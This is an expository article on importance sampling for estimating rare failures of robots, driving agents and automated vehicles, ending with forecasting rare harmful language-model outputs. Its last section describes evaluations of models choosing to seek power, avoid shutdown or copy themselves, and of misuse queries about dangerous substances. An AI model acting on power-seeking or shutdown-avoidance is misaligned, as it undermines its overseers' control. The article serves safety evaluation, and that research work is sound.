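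Staging a crossing in every run would halve the number of runs again, to about 10,000. To reduce it further, the tester has to make the robot's mistakes more common too. Suppose they all happen under a kind of lighting found at 2% of crossings, where the robot errs half the time. Staging only those crossings would give the same accuracy in about 100 runs. But if some crashes happen under other lighting, the proposal gives them a probability of zero and the estimate leaves them out.

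### Insurance against a bad proposal

*Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) recommends including the ordinary distribution p in the proposal q. If a share 1 − α of the cases comes from p, then q(x) is at least (1 − α)p(x), so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). This *defensive mixture* can produce every failure that ordinary operation can. The half-and-half test of the delivery robot is almost the same, and all its weights are below 2.

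Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use the cap to turn an estimate into a guarantee. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. They tested it on a simulated car that brakes less sharply than its designers assumed. The bound approached the true failure probability roughly in proportion to 1/n, whereas the standard bound from plain sampling approached it in proportion to 1/√n.

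For very rare failures, however, the last term can dominate. With 20,000 runs, 95% confidence and a maximum weight W of 2, the delivery robot's estimated crash rate would be around 0.00001, but the guaranteed limit would be about 0.00087. Reducing the last term alone to 0.00001 would take 1.7 million runs. If the tester knew for certain that crashes happen only at crossings, W would be 0.002 and the same 20,000 runs would give a limit of about 0.000014.

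The formula is conservative, which explains part of this gap. The rest arises because the tester doesn't know where the crashes happen and so has to check the ordinary runs too.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

With a neural-network policy, the tester rarely knows in advance where the failures are. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict them in two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drives a racing car and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, an agent controls a humanoid body and fails if it falls over. The tester can choose the starting condition x, which is the shape of the track or the starting pose, but can't control the randomness that follows. Each starting condition therefore has a failure probability f(x) between 0 and 1, rather than a definite outcome.

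Running the finished agent and recording its failures would have been an impractical way to train the predictor, because failures were so rare. The median humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes, after training for fewer than 300,000. Collecting enough falls to learn from would have taken more episodes than training the agent.

Uesato and colleagues used the training records instead, because earlier versions of the agent had failed much more often. They discarded the start of training, when failures were constant, and kept the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. The predictor's inputs were the starting condition, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training process added to the agent's actions.

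They explain why weaker agents are useful with a simple model in which the probability of failure is f = g(x) × h(agent), where g is the difficulty of the starting condition and h is the agent's general unreliability. An earlier version that fails 100 times as often provides 100 times as many failures to learn g from. Even a large error in h for the final agent does no harm, because it multiplies every prediction by the same number, which changes neither the ranking of the starting conditions nor the proposal.

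### Why the square root?

Because the tester can't control everything, drawing only failures is no longer possible. The best available proposal is the one that minimises Σ p(x)² f(x)/q(x) while its probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q(x) = p(x)√f(x) / Σ p(x′)√f(x′).

Suppose two tracks are equally common, and the agent crashes 1% of the time on the twisty one and 0.01% of the time on the gentle one. Crashes are 100 times as likely on the twisty track, but the best proposal draws that track only 10 times as often as the gentle one. Sampling from this proposal takes about 40% fewer runs than plain sampling for the same precision.

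Drawing the twisty track 100 times as often gives exactly the same variance as plain sampling. This produces more crashes, but the rare crash on the gentle track then has 100 times the weight of one on the twisty track, and the uneven weights cancel the benefit. The square root is the best compromise between seeing more failures and keeping their weights similar. If the tester controlled all the randomness, the square root would change nothing, because f(x) would always be 0 or 1.

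In practice, Uesato and colleagues estimate the failure rate as follows:

1. Draw a starting condition from the ordinary distribution.
2. Keep it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. Otherwise, draw again.
3. Run the agent, and if it fails, add 1 divided by that square root to a running total.
4. Divide the total by the number of runs, and multiply by the average of the square roots over many ordinary starting conditions.

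Rejecting a starting condition takes very little compute because only the predictor has to run. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as its prediction is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

### Finding a failure is easier than measuring the rate

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor just to find a failure. They drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table shows the number of episodes needed for both tasks. The search figures are medians over five agents, and an estimate counts as successful if it is within a factor of 3 of the true rate 95% of the time.

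| Goal | With predictor | Plain sampling | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find one failure, driving | 5 | 1,000 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 33 | 110,000 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate, driving | 750 | 11,000 | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 15,000 | 510,000 | 34 times |

For the humanoid, finding a failure took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

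The gains are much larger for search because any failure will do, so the tester can keep trying the most dangerous starting conditions. An estimate has to account for every kind of failure, including those that begin from poses the predictor considers fairly safe. It also takes several failures, whose weights differ. With the predictor, going from finding one humanoid failure to estimating the rate raised the cost about 450 times. With plain sampling it rose less than 5 times, because plain sampling already draws failures in their ordinary proportions. (This comparison is rough, since the two tests may not have used the same agents.)

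Uesato and colleagues argue that the accurate estimates also show that the predictor covered the possible failures well. If it had badly undersampled some of them, their huge weights would have made the estimates erratic. This argument is convincing for these two tasks because the researchers had measured the true failure rates with 5 million plain driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. A tester with a new agent has no measured failure rate to compare the estimates with.

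### Which of 50 agents is safest?

A developer often has many saved versions of an agent and wants to release the most reliable one. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. With plain sampling, 36 of them never failed, so the tester had no basis for choosing among those 36. Using the predictor quickly identified the weak versions, and the version chosen with it was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by plain sampling. Taking the last version would not have worked well either, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

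They also tried a simpler alternative to the predictor, which reruns the starting conditions that caused failures in training, most recent first. This cut the median humanoid search from 110,000 episodes to 10,000. But for one of the five humanoid agents, none of the old failures recurred. In driving, fewer than 20 of the recorded tracks could occur in the test, and none of those caused a crash. An agent can learn to handle the exact situations where it once failed and still fail in others, so a tester who relied only on replay could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

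### What if the final agent fails in a new way?

The predictor assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures. Uesato and colleagues say that the approach is insufficient if the failures are unrelated. For example, an early delivery robot might ignore traffic signals and fail at every busy crossing. A later version might follow the signals but mistake an illuminated advertisement for a green light. A tester guided by the early failures would check busy crossings rather than ones with advertisements.

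Two features of the predictor reduce this risk somewhat. It tends to overestimate failure probabilities because it learned from weaker agents. The humanoid version also compares each pose with the 32 most similar ones on record and raises the predicted failure probability if none is close.

They also recommend running plain sampling in parallel. If plain sampling finds at least several failures, the tester uses its estimate; otherwise, the tester uses the predictor's. At worst, this takes twice as long as plain sampling alone.

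When failures are fairly common, this protects against a useless predictor with little extra testing. But if a new kind of failure is too rare for plain sampling to find, the tester has only the predictor's estimate, which may be far too low. Uesato and colleagues reply that plain sampling would probably have revealed nothing in such cases anyway. That is a good reason to use the predictor to find failures, but a weaker reason to trust its estimate of their probability.

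### Changing what happens during a run

Uesato and colleagues change only the start of a run, but many failures depend on what happens later, such as a badly timed gust or another driver's swerve. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, learn a proposal for every step. Let x be a disturbance, d(x|s) its ordinary probability in state s, and q(x|s) its probability under the proposal. The probability of a whole run also depends on how the simulator responds, but that part is the same under both distributions and cancels. The weight of a run is therefore

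w = Π d(xₜ|sₜ)/q(xₜ|sₜ),

where Π means multiplying over all steps. The tester has to know how likely each disturbance is, but not the equations inside the simulator.

The best proposal follows from a familiar quantity. If a failure earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, then V(s) is the probability of eventually failing from state s, and Q(s, x) is that probability after disturbance x. When the disturbance fully determines the next state, the best proposal is

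q*(x|s) = d(x|s) × Q(s, x)/V(s).

The ideal sampling distribution makes each disturbance more common in proportion to how much it raises the chance of failure. Each step then multiplies the run's weight by V(sₜ)/Q(sₜ, xₜ), where V(sₜ) is the probability of failure from state sₜ and Q(sₜ, xₜ) is that probability given disturbance xₜ. Since Q(sₜ, xₜ) equals V(sₜ₊₁), neighbouring factors cancel. If the values are exact, every failing run therefore has the weight V(s₀), which is the overall failure probability μ, however long the run is.

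Corso and colleagues tried two ways to approximate this proposal. One learns Q, and the other makes the disturbances from failing runs more probable. Because few runs fail at first, both methods begin by counting the worst runs in each batch as failures, then gradually tighten the definition.

Both methods were tested on a controller that balances a pendulum for 20 steps against random pushes and fails about twice in 100,000 runs. With 50,000 runs, plain sampling was off by 103% on average. A single learned proposal of the second type was off by 51%, because it learned to topple the pendulum to only one side. With two proposals, each could cover one side, and the error fell to 10%. Learning Q worked less well, with an error of 30% for two proposals. Neither method worked when each disturbance had many components.

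### Updating after every step

In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) present a method called Accelerated Policy Evaluation. It uses the same kind of weighted temporal-difference update as Frank and colleagues, which needs only the weight for one step at a time and so avoids multiplying weights over a whole run. V(s) is again the probability of eventually failing from state s. Xu and colleagues treat the whole environment as an adversary and use the current estimates of V to decide which of the environment's actions to make more common, rather than choosing one event in advance. A minimum probability for each action keeps the one-step weights bounded.

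In one test, a car turned left across the path of another, with a crash probability of 1.7 in a million. Plain sampling would need 1.76 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. The new method's estimate stabilized after about 1,000 runs, and by then 75% of its simulated runs ended in a crash.

The estimate averaged 2.8 in a million over five repetitions, with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million, so it gave only a rough order of magnitude. Xu and colleagues also helped the method by making the other car's behaviour more variable than normal. In a lunar-landing task with a failure rate of 1.3 in 1,000, plain sampling had only a third of the method's overall error. The method seems worthwhile only when failures are too rare for plain sampling to find.

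### Why do long products of weights become unstable?

If the proposal is only approximately right, the factors no longer cancel. Suppose a disturbance has a 10% chance at each step, and the proposal raises this to 20%. Each step multiplies the weight by 0.5 if the disturbance happens and by 1.125 if it doesn't. The average factor is 1, as it should be, but the average squared factor is 1.0625. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight after T steps is 1.0625ᵀ, which is 3.4 for 20 steps, about 430 for 100 steps and about 184,000 for 200 steps.

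Owen measures the damage with the *effective sample size*,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. In this example, 10,000 runs of 100 steps are worth about 23.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in estimating one policy's reward from another policy's runs. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of runs needed can double with each extra step. A common fix, dividing the weighted total by the sum of the weights, does not remove this exponential growth.

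One remedy is to change the distributions of fewer variables. Owen estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length will take more than 70 days, when the average is about 18. When Owen quadrupled the average length of every task, 10,000 samples had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one of them had 43% of the total weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 samples, the effective sample size was about 7,470, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with plain sampling.

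The same reasoning applies to agents. If only one step in a 100-step run affects whether the agent fails, changing the disturbances at every step instead of just that one multiplies the weight by 99 extra factors that add only noise. A good criticality measure could therefore help a tester decide which steps to leave unchanged.

### Newer methods for long runs

Liu and colleagues weight individual visits to states instead of whole runs. In their example, the states form a circle, and one policy usually moves clockwise while the other usually moves anticlockwise. Few long runs are likely under both policies, so the weights for whole runs vary enormously. Yet the two policies visit any given state equally often, so the tester only has to correct for the action taken at each visit. In general, the visit frequencies differ, and a network has to learn their ratio from data. That is hard for states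 just before a rare failure, because the data may contain hardly any such states.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) keeps whole-run weights but fits the proposal more carefully. The method maintains a collection of runs and repeatedly generates a candidate replacement for each one. The candidate always replaces the old run if its weight is larger, and otherwise does so with a probability equal to its weight divided by the old run's. The weights also include a smooth score for how close each run came to failure, so near misses can guide the search early on. Over time the collection comes to resemble the real mix of failures, and the proposal is fitted to match it.

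They tested this on four simulated systems that fail between 2 and 7 times in 100,000 runs. With 50,000 runs per estimate, the average errors were:

| System | Steps | Plain sampling | Corso and colleagues | Delecki and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 20 | 81% | 47% | 6% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 54% | 91% | 18% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 100 | 28% | 41% | 9% |
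| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 200 | 74% | 94% | 9% |

The lowest errors are about as small as this test could detect, because the "true" rates came from 10 million plain runs and were uncertain by 4% to 7%. The comparison may be a little unfair to Corso and colleagues, whose method got within 10% on the pendulum when it used two proposals. But the F-16 results show that a product of 200 weights can be stable if the proposal is good enough.

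The shape of the proposal distribution also matters. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses heavier-tailed distributions, which give unusual cases more probability. In a test problem with three separate failure regions, this method found one that a lighter-tailed version missed.

Near misses are easy to score for two aircraft, but often hard to score for a language-model agent, because an event such as deleting a backup either happens or doesn't. Yang and colleagues use an altered copy of the language model as the proposal. They adjust the copy's parameters to make the event more likely, guided by a separate signal that only has to be related to the event. They penalize the copy for departing too far from the original model at each step, and increase the penalty when the effective sample size falls.

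For one family of events, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training the copy is counted. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for a typical event this rare were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is crude, but enough to tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk. The effective sample size is an imperfect safeguard because it reflects only the outputs that the copy produces, so it can be high even when the copy never produces some kinds of failure.

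## How were tests of automated vehicles made a thousand times shorter?

An automated car's crash rate is hard to measure because crashes are very rare and each run involves many other drivers, who can change what they do several times a second. A tester who alters every driver's behaviour throughout a run has to multiply thousands of importance weights together. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports a test that needs roughly a thousandth of the usual number of runs. The surrounding cars drive normally except at selected moments, when one of them may do something dangerous, such as cutting in. A neural network learns how often this should happen, and importance weights correct the crash count afterwards.

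### One car misbehaves at a time

The test runs in a traffic simulator based on two large sets of recorded human driving. Every tenth of a second, the simulator selects one of 33 actions for each surrounding car: a left lane change, a right lane change, or one of 31 levels of braking or acceleration. In ordinary simulated traffic, the probabilities of these actions match the recordings.

In the accelerated test, a hand-built formula picks the car that poses the greatest risk to the vehicle under test and a dangerous manoeuvre for that car to make. The network outputs only ε, the probability that the car makes this manoeuvre. As in Frank and colleagues' method, the step's weight is the ordinary probability of what the car did divided by its probability in the test. All the other cars keep their ordinary probabilities, so each contributes a factor of 1. Few factors in a run's total weight therefore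 differ from 1, which keeps the product fairly stable. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) had already shown that such sparse changes could greatly reduce the required mileage, but they relied on hand-written rules, whereas the 2023 study learns ε.

The network's job is to make the final estimate as precise as possible, so Feng and colleagues derive its reward from the estimate's variance. Let P be the distribution of runs in ordinary traffic, q the distribution the network produces, and b the distribution that supplies its training data. A training run earns

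−(P/q) × (P/b) if it ends in a crash, and 0 otherwise.

Averaged over runs drawn from b, this equals −Σ P²/q over all crashes, which is the negative of the part of the variance that depends on q. The penalty is largest for crashes that are fairly common in ordinary traffic but that the network has made rare.

### Leaving out the steps where nothing is at stake

Most training steps contain no useful information about crashes, because of the curse of rarity. *Dense* reinforcement learning leaves those steps out. Since the network controls the surrounding cars, a critical state here is one where *their* actions matter, not those of the vehicle under test. Feng and colleagues define a state as uncritical if

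Q(s, a) = V(s) for every action a,

which means that no action changes the expected result.

At each step, training adds a term Q(s, a) × ∇log π(a|s) to the gradient. Since π × ∇log π = ∇π, the average of this term in an uncritical state is

Σ π(a|s) × V(s) × ∇log π(a|s) = V(s) × ∇Σ π(a|s) = V(s) × ∇1 = 0.

The cancellation that Liu and Feng assume therefore follows from the definition of an uncritical state, and training can drop these terms.

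To see how much noise this removes, take one network parameter at a time. Let g be a step's contribution to the gradient, m the average of g, and ρ the share of steps that are critical. The ordinary variance is E[g²] − m², where E means the average. Dropping uncritical steps leaves m as it was and can only lower E[g²]. If contributions are about as large in uncritical states as in critical ones, E[g²] falls to ρE[g²], and

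ρE[g²] − m² ≤ ρ(E[g²] − m²).

Liu and Feng use this bound to explain the curse of rarity. Feng and colleagues argue that the assumption of equal size is valid early in training, when the policy and its value estimates are still random.

The theorem does not provide a way to find the uncritical states. Dropping a critical step biases the gradient, because it removes a term whose average isn't zero, whereas keeping too many steps only leaves some noise in. The retained steps must therefore include every critical state. Feng and colleagues select them with a hand-built measure that deliberately overestimates the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second. This seems reasonable for motorway traffic, but a short horizon could miss a move that sets up a crash much later.

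Dense learning also connects the remaining critical steps, so temporal-difference learning updates each critical state's value estimate from that of the next critical state, not from an equally uninformed estimate one step later. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and forced the test vehicle to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes and caused a collision. Dense learning links the two manoeuvres directly and skips the 28 uncritical steps between them.

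Feng and colleagues first tried this on a simpler problem, in which the network only had to cause crashes. It controlled the eight nearest cars on a 400-metre stretch of three-lane highway and earned 20 points for each crash. Dense learning discarded 80.5% of complete runs and 99.3% of steps, so by the theorem less than 1% of the variance should have remained. The network learned to cause crashes, in one case by boxing in the test vehicle with three cars. The same algorithm trained on every step made no progress.

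### 190 million runs or 91,000

The basic experiment for measuring the crash rate used simulated 400-metre runs on a two-lane highway. In ordinary traffic, the test vehicle crashed in about one in 6 million runs (1.58 × 10⁻⁷). Estimating this rate with a 90% confidence interval of no more than 30% either side would have taken 190 million runs in ordinary traffic, enough to see about 30 crashes. With the learned traffic, it took 91,000 runs on average, about 2,100 times fewer.

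The learned traffic produced crashes in 3.21 × 10⁻³ of runs, about 20,000 times the ordinary rate. After weighting, the estimate agreed with the ordinary rate. The number of runs needed fell by less than a factor of 20,000 because the weights were uneven. The 91,000 runs would contain about 290 crashes, which together are only as informative as 30 crashes in ordinary traffic.

Feng and colleagues checked the result against 234 million runs in ordinary traffic. At the rate they found, those runs would contain only about 37 crashes, so the check could easily miss an error of 20%. They also found agreement on crash types and impact speeds, but those comparisons split the same few crashes into smaller groups.

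The saving held up for longer runs. On a three-lane highway, the results were:

| Length of run | Runs needed, ordinary traffic | Runs needed, learned traffic | Reduction | Runs with no critical step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 times | 92% |
| 2 km | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 times | 80% |
| 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times | 59% |
| 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times | 9% |

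A 25 km run, about the length of an average American commute, almost always contains a critical moment, but dense learning still skipped 99.76% of the steps. In a model of a busy German roundabout, the number of runs fell from 8.91 million to 3,760.

These counts leave out the simulation needed to train the network, which ran on 500 processor cores. But testers can reuse the trained network. When Feng and colleagues applied it to a second simulated vehicle without retraining, the estimate was still accurate and took about a thousandth of the usual runs.

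The learned traffic also produces many near misses, which Feng and colleagues suggested could help train the vehicles. Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that training on crash data and on simulated and real near misses can improve safety by up to 90%.

### How the test can miss crashes and still look precise

The reward involves two distributions, q and b. If they are the same, the network trains on the traffic it generates, which is called *on-policy* learning. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the resulting test underestimated the vehicle's crash rate, even though crashes had become much more common during training.

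For example, suppose that in ordinary traffic, crashes after a cut-in and crashes after hard braking each occur once in a million runs. The network makes cut-in crashes 10,000 times more common and braking crashes 1,000 times rarer. This is possible because ε can go as high as 0.999, which makes the car's other actions about 1,000 times rarer. In 100,000 runs, the tester will see about 1,000 cut-in crashes but has only a one in 10,000 chance of seeing a braking crash. The estimated crash rate will almost certainly be close to one in a million, half the true rate, and the large number of crashes will make it look precise.

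The weights still make the estimate right on average, but that doesn't help a tester who runs the test once. The average is right only because, once in 10,000 such tests, a braking crash will appear with a weight of 1,000 and push the estimate far too high.

The huge penalty for a braking crash is meant to prevent this, but a network that trains only on its own traffic almost never produces such a crash and so almost never receives the penalty. Making awkward crashes rarer can then look like an improvement. Feng and colleagues prove that the best distribution for collecting training data is proportional to q*²/q, where q* is the ideal proposal and q is the network's current one. The training data should therefore be richest in the crashes that the network rarely generates but should, which are the ones on-policy learning supplies least.

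Because q* is unknown, they use a fixed exploratory policy. At each critical moment, the selected car makes the dangerous manoeuvre with 1% probability and otherwise follows its ordinary behaviour. This isn't optimal, but it worked in all their experiments, and they say that 5% or 10% would also be effective.

The fix still depends on the hand-built formula, because the exploratory policy makes a manoeuvre more common only if the formula rates it as dangerous. If the formula doesn't cover some way of crashing, that crash will be about as rare in training as it is on the road.

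### Real cars in virtual traffic

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two tracks in Michigan. The surrounding cars were virtual, and the simulator sent their positions to the Lincoln by radio. On a highway track, the estimate reached the same precision after 156 runs, where ordinary traffic would have required 25 million. On an urban track, it took 117 runs instead of 21 million.

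This is a reduction of more than 100,000 times, but it isn't comparable to the simulation results. With the realistic traffic models, even the accelerated test would have taken around 10,000 laps, too many for an academic group. Feng and colleagues therefore used simplified traffic models on the tracks, and the crash rates they measured there apply only to that artificial traffic. Such a precise estimate from 156 runs required at least one run in six to end in a virtual crash. Mcity, the centre that runs the urban track, says in its press release *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) that the method can cut test mileage by 99.99%. In the simulations with realistic traffic, the reduction was closer to 99.9%.

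The tests also covered only part of what can go wrong on a road. Feng and colleagues refer to a scheme that divides a driving scenario into six layers:

- road geometry
- road furniture and rules
- temporary changes and events
- moving objects
- environmental conditions, such as weather
- digital information

They mainly modelled road geometry and other vehicles. This test would not vary the lighting or signal layout that the Tallinn delivery robot's operator blamed for its collision. The track tests also did not show whether the Lincoln's own sensors would have detected the other cars, because the Lincoln received their positions by radio.

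### What if the stand-in drives more carefully than the car?

To decide which manoeuvres are dangerous, the tester needs to know how the vehicle under test would respond to them, which is what the test is supposed to find out. The hand-built formula gets around this by using a stand-in, usually a simple model of a driver. It scores each surrounding car by

Σ over manoeuvres: ordinary probability × chance that the stand-in would crash.

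If this were calculated from the real vehicle's crash probabilities, it would be the V(s) in the ideal proposal that Corso and colleagues approximate. When a stand-in replaces the real vehicle, the result depends on how similarly the two drive.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail. In the paper's simulation, an automated car overtakes two others, one of which may pull out in front of it. When the test was designed around a more cautious driver than the car under test, the estimated crash rate did not converge to the true rate. The cautious driver would have avoided some of the crashes, so the test rarely included the situations that led to them.

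Building the test from three stand-ins with different driving styles solved the problem for all three cars tested, and took 27 to 36 times fewer runs than testing in ordinary traffic. The researchers then used 35,000 to 49,000 trial runs to adjust the mix for each car, which cut the number of test runs by a further 22% to 38%. The learning method is proven to converge only if the stand-ins together flag every state that is critical for the car under test. More varied stand-ins make this more likely, but the tester can't confirm it in advance.

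Another approach is to correct the prediction during the test. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a network on the failures of a stand-in agent, then retrain it as results come in from the real one. They draw a fixed share of test cases from the ordinary distribution and the rest from cases that the network predicts are risky. As in Hesterberg's defensive mixture, every possible failure keeps some chance of selection, though that chance is tiny for a very rare failure that the network fails to predict.

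Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* that simulated drivers may not represent real traffic, so they use recordings instead. They select 118 cases from 55,920 ordinary driving segments and 90 crashes, all recorded in a large American study. They deliberately include unusual situations, and weight the cases so that the set as a whole resembles the full collection. A test track or simulator could plausibly recreate 118 cases. But 90 crashes are a small sample of the ways a car can crash, and the collection excludes single-vehicle crashes.

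A tester who only wants to find failures doesn't need weights. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) searched variations on real crashes in China for ones that Baidu's Apollo driving software handles badly. The search covered 96.83% of the crash scenarios. This helps developers find faults, but it doesn't show how often the software would crash on the road.

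### Does the simulated crash rate match the road?

The newest evidence is in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes several of the 2023 researchers. They tested a newer version of Autoware on a simulated copy of the urban track. About 3,500 laps took 936 hours of computing and gave an estimated crash rate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, about 1,000 times that of an average human driver. According to the companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they chose dangerous manoeuvres with the 2021 method, so the test does not use dense reinforcement learning.

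The test found a previously unknown fault in Autoware. If another car edged into a small roundabout at the wrong moment, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, so a fixed set of scenarios could easily have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

Autoware was an easy test of the estimation method, though. It crashed about once every 330 miles, so 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would have produced about 30 crashes, enough for the precision the 2023 study aimed for. Accelerated testing matters much more for a car that is nearly as safe as a human driver.

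Liu and colleagues also report that their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in five years of Michigan crash records. The rates match partly because the simulator was tuned to real crash data. Simulated drivers sometimes make errors, such as failing to notice a nearby car, and Liu and colleagues repeatedly adjusted how often each kind of error occurs until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics. The close match is therefore weak evidence that the simulated crashes unfold the way real ones do.

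The comparison also covers only human drivers. A stronger check would be to predict the crash rate of an automated car that already has a long record on public roads, such as Waymo's. The simulation would have to include the car's perception, which the Autoware test bypassed by giving the software the exact positions of other road users. Liu and colleagues call the gap between simulation and reality one of the most significant challenges for this kind of test.

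The focus on dangerous behaviour by other drivers is another limitation. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. Making other drivers more dangerous won't make a car's mistakes in easy traffic more common, so the accelerated test's 91,000 short runs might not include any.

Partly for this reason, Liu and colleagues added a separate test of 14 basic driving skills, with cases at several levels of difficulty. Autoware passed six of the 14. It handled traffic lights correctly every time but hit pedestrians in 79% of the cases where they crossed outside a crosswalk.

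## How are rare harmful acts by language models estimated?

In a driving simulator, crashes are easy to detect, and traffic recordings show how often other cars cut in. Testers of language models usually have neither advantage, because another model has to judge whether an output is harmful and nobody knows exactly what users will type.

A language model also picks its words at random, according to probabilities it computes, so the same query can lead to different outputs. Suppose a model produces an average of one harmful output per million queries. Every query might carry a one-in-a-million chance of harm, or one query in 500,000 might carry a 50% chance and the rest none. In the second case, anyone who finds a bad query can get harmful outputs about half the time by repeating it.

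Researchers therefore estimate two different quantities. One is the probability that a given input leads to a harmful output. The other is the probability that at least one input among many does. If query i has probability pᵢ, the latter is

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), multiplied over all queries.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call pᵢ the query's *elicitation probability*. Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries where it is highest, and a test with 1,000 queries will probably not include the worst one in 100,000. They extrapolate to it as follows:

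1. Measure p for each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and note S(ψ), the share of test queries that score at least that high.
3. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. For n queries, find the score that only one query in n should reach, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three distributions. If this is the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line for high scores. Jones and colleagues give an informal argument for expecting a Gumbel here, but their main evidence is that the forecasts work.

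On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies log p by the same factor. If the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase. The forecast for the worst query is then 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, in 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, in 100,000.

They tested this on misuse and misaligned actions. For misuse, they generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 questions on dangerous chemical and biological substances. For misaligned actions, they generated 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and had the model answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a log-normal distribution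 to all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Top-ten fit | Log-normal fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

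The forecasts extrapolated from between 100 and 1,000 test queries to as many as 90,000, or 500,000 when estimating the chance of at least one harmful output. These ranges are the basis for the claim that the method can forecast up to three orders of magnitude more queries than were tested. The top-ten fit also errs in the safer direction, underestimating the highest misuse probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

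Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest misuse probability were within a factor of ten. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A fit to ten points depends heavily on which queries the test includes.

Most of the misuse forecasts also predict a proxy for harm. Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mainly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which the model can compute in a single pass. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked each one for the key word. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, although probabilities measured this way can't span much more than two or three orders of magnitude.

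The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as later queries. A beta test may satisfy this for ordinary users, but not for attackers who change their approach when something fails. Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion would also extend the line by six orders of magnitude, twice as far as anyone has checked.

### Estimating the risk of a single input

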